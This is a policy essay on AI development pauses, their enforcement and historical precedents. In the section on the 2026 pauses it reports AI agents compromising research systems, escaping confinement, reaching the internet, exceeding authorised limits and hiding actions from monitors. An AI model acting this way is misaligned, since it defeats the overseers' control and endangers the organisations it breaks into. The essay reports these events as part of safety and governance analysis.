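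Four subscribers to AI services have already filed a proposed antitrust class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this reduces the value of their subscriptions.

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October AI companies were seeking a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks companies that ask for both new regulation and an exemption want to keep out competitors. "Everyone should be deeply suspicious," he said (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express).

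A 2014 government statement says that companies are unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical details of cyber threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but a favourable answer would not stop customers or states from suing.

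A reliable exemption would therefore have to come from Congress. The exemption could list what companies may agree on, such as limits on training compute, put a government agency in charge of the talks, and expire after a few years. If Congress instead ordered every developer to pause, they would need no exemption, because they would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement among themselves.

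### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft. He proposed compulsory testing and a government power to block the release of dangerous models. By November he wanted the power to extend to training. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for a law on companies at or near the frontier:

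1. Companies assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or approved outside body tests and audits models. If the risk is unacceptable, the authorities can block release, training or internal use.
3. Companies admit independent evaluators with employee-like access.
4. Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The regulator can extend the wait.
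5. Models that reach set levels of capability have to meet matching safety and security standards, or the authorities can stop their training or deployment.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws in most areas. Companies that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

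Amodei opposes a pause, but his second and fifth principles would let a regulator order developers to stop, a power that American law lacks. The regulator could use that power to enforce a pause by setting a safety standard that no new model could yet meet. A law based on his principles would then do much of what a treaty's implementing law would have to do, though it would cover only a few companies.

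Critics disagree about whether the regulator would be too weak or too powerful. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports but thinks companies could easily write ones that satisfy the law and reveal little. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law while keeping a separate policy of its own. He also doubts that tests and audits will matter unless companies that fail them face consequences. The power to block training is meant to provide such a consequence, but it will work only if officials are willing to use it against a large company with powerful allies.

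In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules in their own favour. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce both dangers. In June, Amodei himself asked for safeguards against political favouritism.

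The speed limit would be the hardest part to enforce. It would apply only to a "much more capable" model, so a company could release improvements in small steps and claim that none was large enough to trigger the wait. Anthropic's 14-day version exempts safety research, and a law with the same exemption would give companies a reason to describe other work as safety research. Evaluators inside the company could challenge such claims if they could see what the new model was working on.

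## What has happened when AI companies paused or were told to?

AI companies halted parts of their work several times in 2026, although US law gives officials no clear power to stop AI training. The US government ordered one halt, and the companies chose the others. The table lists the main cases.

| What stopped | How long | Who decided | Could outsiders check? | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
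| Public release of Anthropic's Mythos | About four months, February to June | Anthropic | Yes, the model was not on sale | Anthropic thought its safeguards were strong enough |
| Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days from 12 June | US Commerce Department | Yes, the models were offline | Anthropic made security commitments |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | OpenAI | No | OpenAI had tightened its security |
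| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI | No | OpenAI went ahead after smaller test runs |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | OpenAI | No | OpenAI had fixed the flaws it found |
| Public release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | OpenAI | Yes, the model was not on sale | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
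| Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Anthropic | Perhaps, through embedded evaluators | Still in force in early December |

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its more powerful cybersecurity model, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

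Another US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this was serious. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. Anthropic obeyed the directive, but said that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

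The Commerce Department relied on two powers. A 2018 law lets it put temporary export controls on new technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in three opinions since 2009 it had told companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

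The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

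This case is good evidence that a government can make a frontier developer halt an activity within hours, even when the company thinks the order is wrong. But this halt was easy to enforce because Anthropic controlled access to the models and any customer could see that they were no longer available. The order did not forbid training, and customers cannot see whether a developer has stopped training.

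The government also did not publish the order or its reasons, which led some people to suspect that it was singling Anthropic out, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). In February the Defense Department had declared the company a supply chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that the two decisions were connected. But when an order is secret, companies cannot prepare to meet its standard, and a foreign government would find it hard to tell whether the order was meant to enforce a treaty or punish a critic.

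Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, sees the June order as a sign that imposed halts do not work, because rival models could already do what worried the government. This is a strong objection to halting one company, but a weaker one to a rule for all developers.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already paused internal access to a model built for very long tasks before it understood the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the pause, which came after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught.

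On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems. It shut down the service that runs code during training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then checked each type of work separately before letting that work resume.

The company announced the larger halts a month later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then it also suspected that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and was holding back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

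OpenAI used the time to separate risky work from the internet and to monitor more of what its models did. It wanted the system to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff to stop the work if they could not rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

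The new barriers failed on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally with tools. Its staff had reacted much faster than in July, and the better monitoring may have helped.

During this second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their confinement, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy route that agents could use without its monitors noticing. It resumed training on 1 October.

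OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, a rival deciding whether to stay paused would have had no public confirmation of the restart. An agreement between companies would therefore need to require them to announce restarts as well as halts.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The cancellation therefore delayed the public's access to a better model by weeks, and OpenAI could keep developing other models in the meantime.

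### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest halt delayed the release of a model, Mythos. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, cites Amodei's claim that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic let selected organisations use a preview from April, and the decision did not stop it from training other models.

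In August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is different because, according to Amodei, no incident caused it. The company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. It is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)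 reports that Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses.

Small-scale research continues, so Anthropic will recover some of the lost time. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both can be right, because a delay can reduce one company's lead and still hardly slow AI as a whole.

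Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pre-training begins. Some indirect evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month in a filing on 26 October, before it went public, and companies can face legal action for lying in such filings. The filing does not show that the delay was long enough to matter.

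It is also hard to tell what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. The company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it still had new products to sell.

### Have the companies let outsiders in?

Evaluators embedded in a company could confirm that it had stopped, if they had enough access. In September, Anthropic promised evaluators the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

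Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one organisation, METR. Since October, six METR employees have had offices, company computers and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, confidential legal material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can object publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

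This access is probably enough for METR to notice if a large training run began early, but no other evaluator has these terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators.

OpenAI has delivered less. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to study its AI monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The company said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

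On 16 November, OpenAI announced four new assessments:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at the company for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control.
- **METR** will study alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

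OpenAI describes this as deep access, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that assessors can see source code and training data where their work requires it. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

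In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms do not meet Altman's promise. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it can publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers can at least judge how much it could have missed.

OpenAI links these assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the US government's term for AI in general). President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company could meet all three commitments without slowing its training.

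The accord may still have helped, since it gave OpenAI a public commitment to meet. But a voluntary arrangement is most likely to fail when evaluators find something the company badly wants to hide. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are also far too short to monitor a pause lasting years. A government enforcing such a pause would need evaluators the company could not remove.

### Would a company stop for longer?

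In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported that Anthropic made the change to avoid slowing its development.

Anthropic's later report *When AI Builds Itself* gave a fuller argument. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) summarises it as saying that a company that stops alone achieves much less than companies that stop together. That gives each company a reason to keep going until an international agreement exists. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic would seldom have the lead its new policy requires.

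The newsletter Transformer's headline about the change, "The end of voluntary pauses", was premature, because OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily paused some work within about six months. But both were protecting their own interests. OpenAI's agents were breaking into its systems, and Anthropic wanted to prevent the theft of its most valuable property. In a long pause, companies would need to stop even when their own systems seemed secure and the danger fell mostly on other people.

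A complete halt would also set companies back much further. Suppose a company is three months ahead of a rival that keeps advancing at the same speed. A six-week halt would halve its lead, a six-month halt would leave it three months behind, and a two-year halt would leave it 21 months behind. Rivals did keep advancing in 2026. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

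A joint pause would remove most of this disadvantage if everyone complied, so a company's refusal to stop alone for a year is weak evidence that it would break a law that also bound its rivals. The companies' willingness to stop for a few weeks is equally weak evidence that they would obey such a law for years, while investors waited for returns and idle chips lost value.

Anthropic will face a slightly harder test in January, when it decides whether to extend its delay. Amodei has said he will extend it if he is not satisfied with the company's security. Doing so while OpenAI and Google keep releasing stronger models would be better evidence of restraint under competition than anything that happened in 2026, especially if METR confirmed that training had not begun.

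## What could be done about countries that refuse or cheat?

No court can make another government keep to a pause, so countries would have to apply the pressure themselves. Their options depend on whether the other country never joined, is cheating in secret or has left openly.

| Situation | What other countries could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A country never joins | Offer benefits for joining, and refuse to sell it chips | It may already have enough chips, or make its own |
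| A member cheats in secret | Inspect suspected sites, protect informants, then impose penalties | The evidence may come too late or be too weak to act on |
| A member leaves openly | Disable its chips, then treat it as a non-member | It may expel the inspectors and keep the chips |

### Can a pause work without every country?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a pause can work without every country joining if its members control the supply of chips. A country outside the agreement would need thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model. It could make them, buy them or rent time on someone else's. Members would refuse to sell it chips or chip-making machines, and would monitor their own data centres so that it could not rent them for forbidden training. The chips it already had would gradually break down or become obsolete.

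Members would have this power because so few companies can do each step of producing AI chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of them. Manufacturing depends on TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and three makers of memory, and this concentration would also help inspectors count chips. ASML buys the mirrors for its most advanced machines from a single German company, Zeiss. A country outside the agreement that wanted to make its own leading chips would have to replace almost all of these companies. The team thinks this would be virtually impossible if the United States, China and their close allies had all joined.

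Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler plan, in which factories stop making new AI chips for anyone. Only dozens of advanced factories would have to stop, and rivals could easily check that they had. Barnett and colleagues say one country might even impose this alone as a last resort. But many of the most important factories are in Taiwan, so a country that tried to stop them by force could start a war.

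Researchers are harder to control than chips, and even a few of the best could greatly help a country outside the agreement by moving there. Members would therefore forbid their citizens to do the banned research abroad as well. Paying former AI developers to do safer work would also make them more expensive to recruit. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that better algorithms developed outside the agreement could eventually cancel out the members' advantage in chips, but expects this would take many years for a country with few chips.

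### Smuggling, Chinese chips and open-weight models

Smuggling would matter much more under a strict limit than under a loose one. Suppose a country smuggled in 1,000 H100s a month and used each one as soon as it arrived. It would pass the MIRI ceiling in about six weeks but need about two and a half years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. Under a limit near the frontier, customs officers could therefore miss some shipments without much harm, provided algorithms did not improve quickly.

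Chinese chip production is a bigger problem if China stays out. The MIRI Technical Governance Team calls China's progress slow but gives no figures. Chinese factories already make AI chips with older machines, and the million or so chips China has would be enough to train frontier models. Export controls could slow the growth of that stock but wouldn't remove the chips already there. The team shows that a pause might work without most countries, but not that it could work without China.

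Chip controls also do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A country outside the agreement could run these models and train them further on a modest number of chips. Every outsider could therefore do at least as much as the best open-weight model available when the pause began would allow. A shortage of chips would still limit how many copies an outsider could run, which matters for large cyberattacks but much less for advice on making a weapon.

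### Benefits and sanctions

The mildest form of pressure is to make membership attractive. Members could use the coalition's data centres for approved purposes, and richer countries could help poorer ones pay for monitoring. OpenAI alone used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development, and a pause would forbid some of that work, so there might be a lot of computing power to share.

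Countries that still refused would lose access to chips and chip-making equipment. Members could also ban imports of AI services from those countries, which would stop companies there from undercutting those that obeyed the rules. Wider trade sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans would come next. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects this pressure to work because most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

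Sanctions do not always work, though. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its weapons despite severe sanctions. Sanctions also usually take years to have much effect, while a large training run takes months. They would work best against a country that had not yet built its data centres.

If a member seemed to be cheating in secret, the others would first need proof. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the accused country would have five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then ordered an inspection, the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, other members could watch the site and search any vehicles that left. This might stop the country from removing chips, but not from deleting records. The council could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

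None of this would work well against the United States or China, because either could veto action against itself. The more realistic penalty is that the other country would resume training. That threat is credible, but carrying it out would end the pause.

A member that left openly would be easier to identify but harder to stop. A government in a hurry could simply ignore the MIRI draft's rule that it must give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest three ways to prepare for this:

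- American and Chinese officials install off-switches in each other's data centres.
- New chips stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.
- Members put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

Expiring licences seem more reliable than off-switches, because the chips would stop working even if the departing country cut all outside connections. But engineers might find a way around the licences. Governments might also be reluctant to accept them, since a rival could use them to shut down hospitals' AI systems during an unrelated dispute.

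### Sabotage and force

If milder measures failed, the MIRI draft would allow any member to take "protective actions" against a forbidden project, including hacking it, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. The member would need credible evidence and would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the action only afterwards, and the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

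Scher and colleagues want the treaty to spell this out because a clear threat is more likely to deter and written limits might prevent abuse. They cite the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. But the charter recognises that right in response to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that a training run counts as one.

Their main precedent is the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear programme. In 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, which delayed the programme but did not end it. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. They also cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq failed to cooperate with weapons inspectors. Five years later the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not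 to exist, which shows how badly governments can misjudge evidence of such programmes.

Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. A coalition might be willing to bomb a data centre in a small country, but the United States and China could not bomb each other's data centres without risking nuclear war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists believe the threat of sabotage could restrain the great powers even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

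They consider a country whose rival is close to building superintelligence. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. The country therefore has good reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Once all governments understand this, none should try to build superintelligence alone, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

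Hendrycks and colleagues list possible attacks in order of severity:

1. spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings;
2. secretly corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often;
3. openly hacking a data centre or the power plant that supplies it;
4. bombing either of them;
5. attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI.

They think defence is impractical. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, could push a project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

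Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of cheating. These objections are weaker against a pause with inspections and penalties. They favour inspections themselves, so that countries can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers, and they also mention joint off-switches. MAIM could therefore help to enforce a treaty, as well as being an alternative to one.

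Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that deterrence needs a clear red line that others can monitor, and the ability and will to carry out the threat. Its example of a red line is training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company rated Critical for cyberattacks, might have crossed such a line, but there is no public sign that any government tried to disable it. This is some evidence against the claim that MAIM already describes relations between the great powers, though successful sabotage might never become public.

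Hendrycks and colleagues note that a developer may not notice secret sabotage, because the results of training are hard to predict. A developer who mistakes sabotage for a bug won't take it as a warning, and one with an ordinary bug might blame a rival. Spies could also miss a breakthrough in algorithms, because it doesn't require a new building.

The greatest danger of MAIM is escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it works only if the main governments already believe in it, since a leader who doesn't might treat an attack on a data centre as the start of a war. They don't consider this objection decisive, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of war.

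In the higher-risk version of the two-country game described earlier, a country that pauses while its rival races loses 50 on average, and an AI catastrophe is a loss of 1,000. Bombing the rival's project would therefore make sense only if the chance of starting a war as bad as that catastrophe was below 5%. If the attacker were only half sure that it had found a forbidden project, the chance would have to be below 2.5%.

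A treaty would make MAIM safer in some respects, because a published compute limit is a clearer trigger than a general fear of falling behind, and inspectors can see more than spies. But bombing a nuclear power would still be almost as dangerous as it is without a treaty.

### The controls that already exist

The United States has begun to organise the chip supply chain, but to compete with China rather than to prepare for a pause. On 15 November 2026, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits the signatories to protecting AI technology and infrastructure from theft and "hostile actors". One of five proposed working groups would promote the use of AI in important industries. The declaration does not mention China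 or any limit on training.

China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA (2026). The ten signatories also did not include some of the countries that a supply coalition would need most: Taiwan (home of TSMC), the Netherlands (ASML) and Germany (Zeiss). Al-Ahed News' *US, Nine Allies Sign Strategic Pact to Secure Global AI Technologies*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Netherlands and Germany would probably join a week later.

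On the same day, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule on access to chips through other countries. American controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. But A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the companies could still rent them in foreign data centres, including some in Southeast Asia.

Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100 chips. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*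 (2026).

To prevent smuggling, the rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers whose suppliers file monthly reports. The new restrictions apply to Singapore even though it had signed the declaration and so belonged to the American group.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the Commerce Department rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". The rule does not limit what American companies may train.

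Even so, parts of it could be useful in a pause. Data centres will have to find out who owns their customers, and the monthly reports will record where some chips go. The threshold would also suit a limit on training compute near the frontier, since 750 H100s would need more than 50 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. But it would be far too high for the MIRI ceiling, which 750 H100s could reach in about 39 days.

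The rule may not survive in court, because it raises the same doubt about remote access as the June order against Anthropic. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it more authority. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also repeals an earlier control on exporting the weights of advanced models. The government had never enforced that control, but a pause would need a similar one.

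The bigger drawback is that controls singling out Chinese companies encourage China to make its own chips, which inspectors would find harder to count. They also make it easier for Beijing to see a pause as another American attempt to hold it back.

On the other hand, the United States could offer to relax its export controls on AI chips if China joins. It made a similar trade in November 2025, when it suspended a rule after trade talks with China. The rule had extended export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Under the MIRI draft, members could normally buy AI chips from each other, so China would regain access by joining. That offer will become less valuable as China's own chips improve, and Chinese buyers have already ordered few of the American chips they are allowed to buy.

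## Have states held back a powerful technology before?

The nuclear powers have stopped testing weapons in the atmosphere, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles, and nearly every country has stopped making the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In the 1970s scientists paused a promising line of research without waiting for governments. But the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Both advocates and critics of an AI pause can find support in this record.

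### Nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The radioactive fallout alarmed people around the world. In 1958 the three governments agreed to stop testing while they negotiated a permanent ban, and all three rushed through more tests before the talks opened on 31 October.

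They had no binding treaty and no inspectors to check compliance. Scientists from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. It asked for 20 inspections a year and later for eight to ten. The Soviet Union offered two or three, and at times none. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Soviet leaders feared inspectors would discover how few nuclear weapons the Soviet Union could deliver.

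The moratorium lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed within weeks. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. That was more than two and a half times the yearly rate before the moratorium, although the earlier figure leaves out underground tests. The Berlin crisis explains some of the increase, but the episode is still a warning that testing can surge when a pause collapses.

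In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could detect without inspectors. They have kept to that ban. But France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere, and the superpowers kept improving their weapons through underground tests. Similarly, under a ban on very large training runs, developers could keep improving AI through research and smaller runs.

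### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop the experiments it considered most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments that involved animal tumour viruses or could make bacteria more toxic or more drug-resistant. Nobody had been hurt, but scientists worried that an altered gut bacterium might escape and spread disease.

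The moratorium was voluntary and had no inspectors, yet every laboratory observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It ended after seven months, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under strict rules. They did not know whether the work was safe, and Berg recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that they had few data to go on.

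The new rules required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The riskiest permitted experiments needed airlocks and protective clothing, and some required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded most of the research, could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. Amodei similarly proposes that safeguards should increase with a model's capabilities, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI developers do not yet have an equally reliable way to contain their models.

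The agreement did not reassure everyone. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the roughly five years of angry hearings, draft laws and lawsuits that followed. The feared harms never appeared, and regulators gradually relaxed the rules.

Commercial interests soon became involved. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. One of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new safety rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for later disputes, partly because they involved more economic self-interest. An AI pause would have to begin after a commercial race had already started.

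The biotechnology industry still grew under regulation. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules on recombinant DNA around Boston helped companies to operate there.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and 189 states have joined.

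The convention has no inspectors. Britain's draft included on-site inspections and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both, according to historian Milton Leitenberg's testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

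In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that hid weapons work behind civilian biotechnology. Davis (1999) estimates in *Nuclear blindness* that it employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with perhaps another 15,000 at military sites. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes how Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

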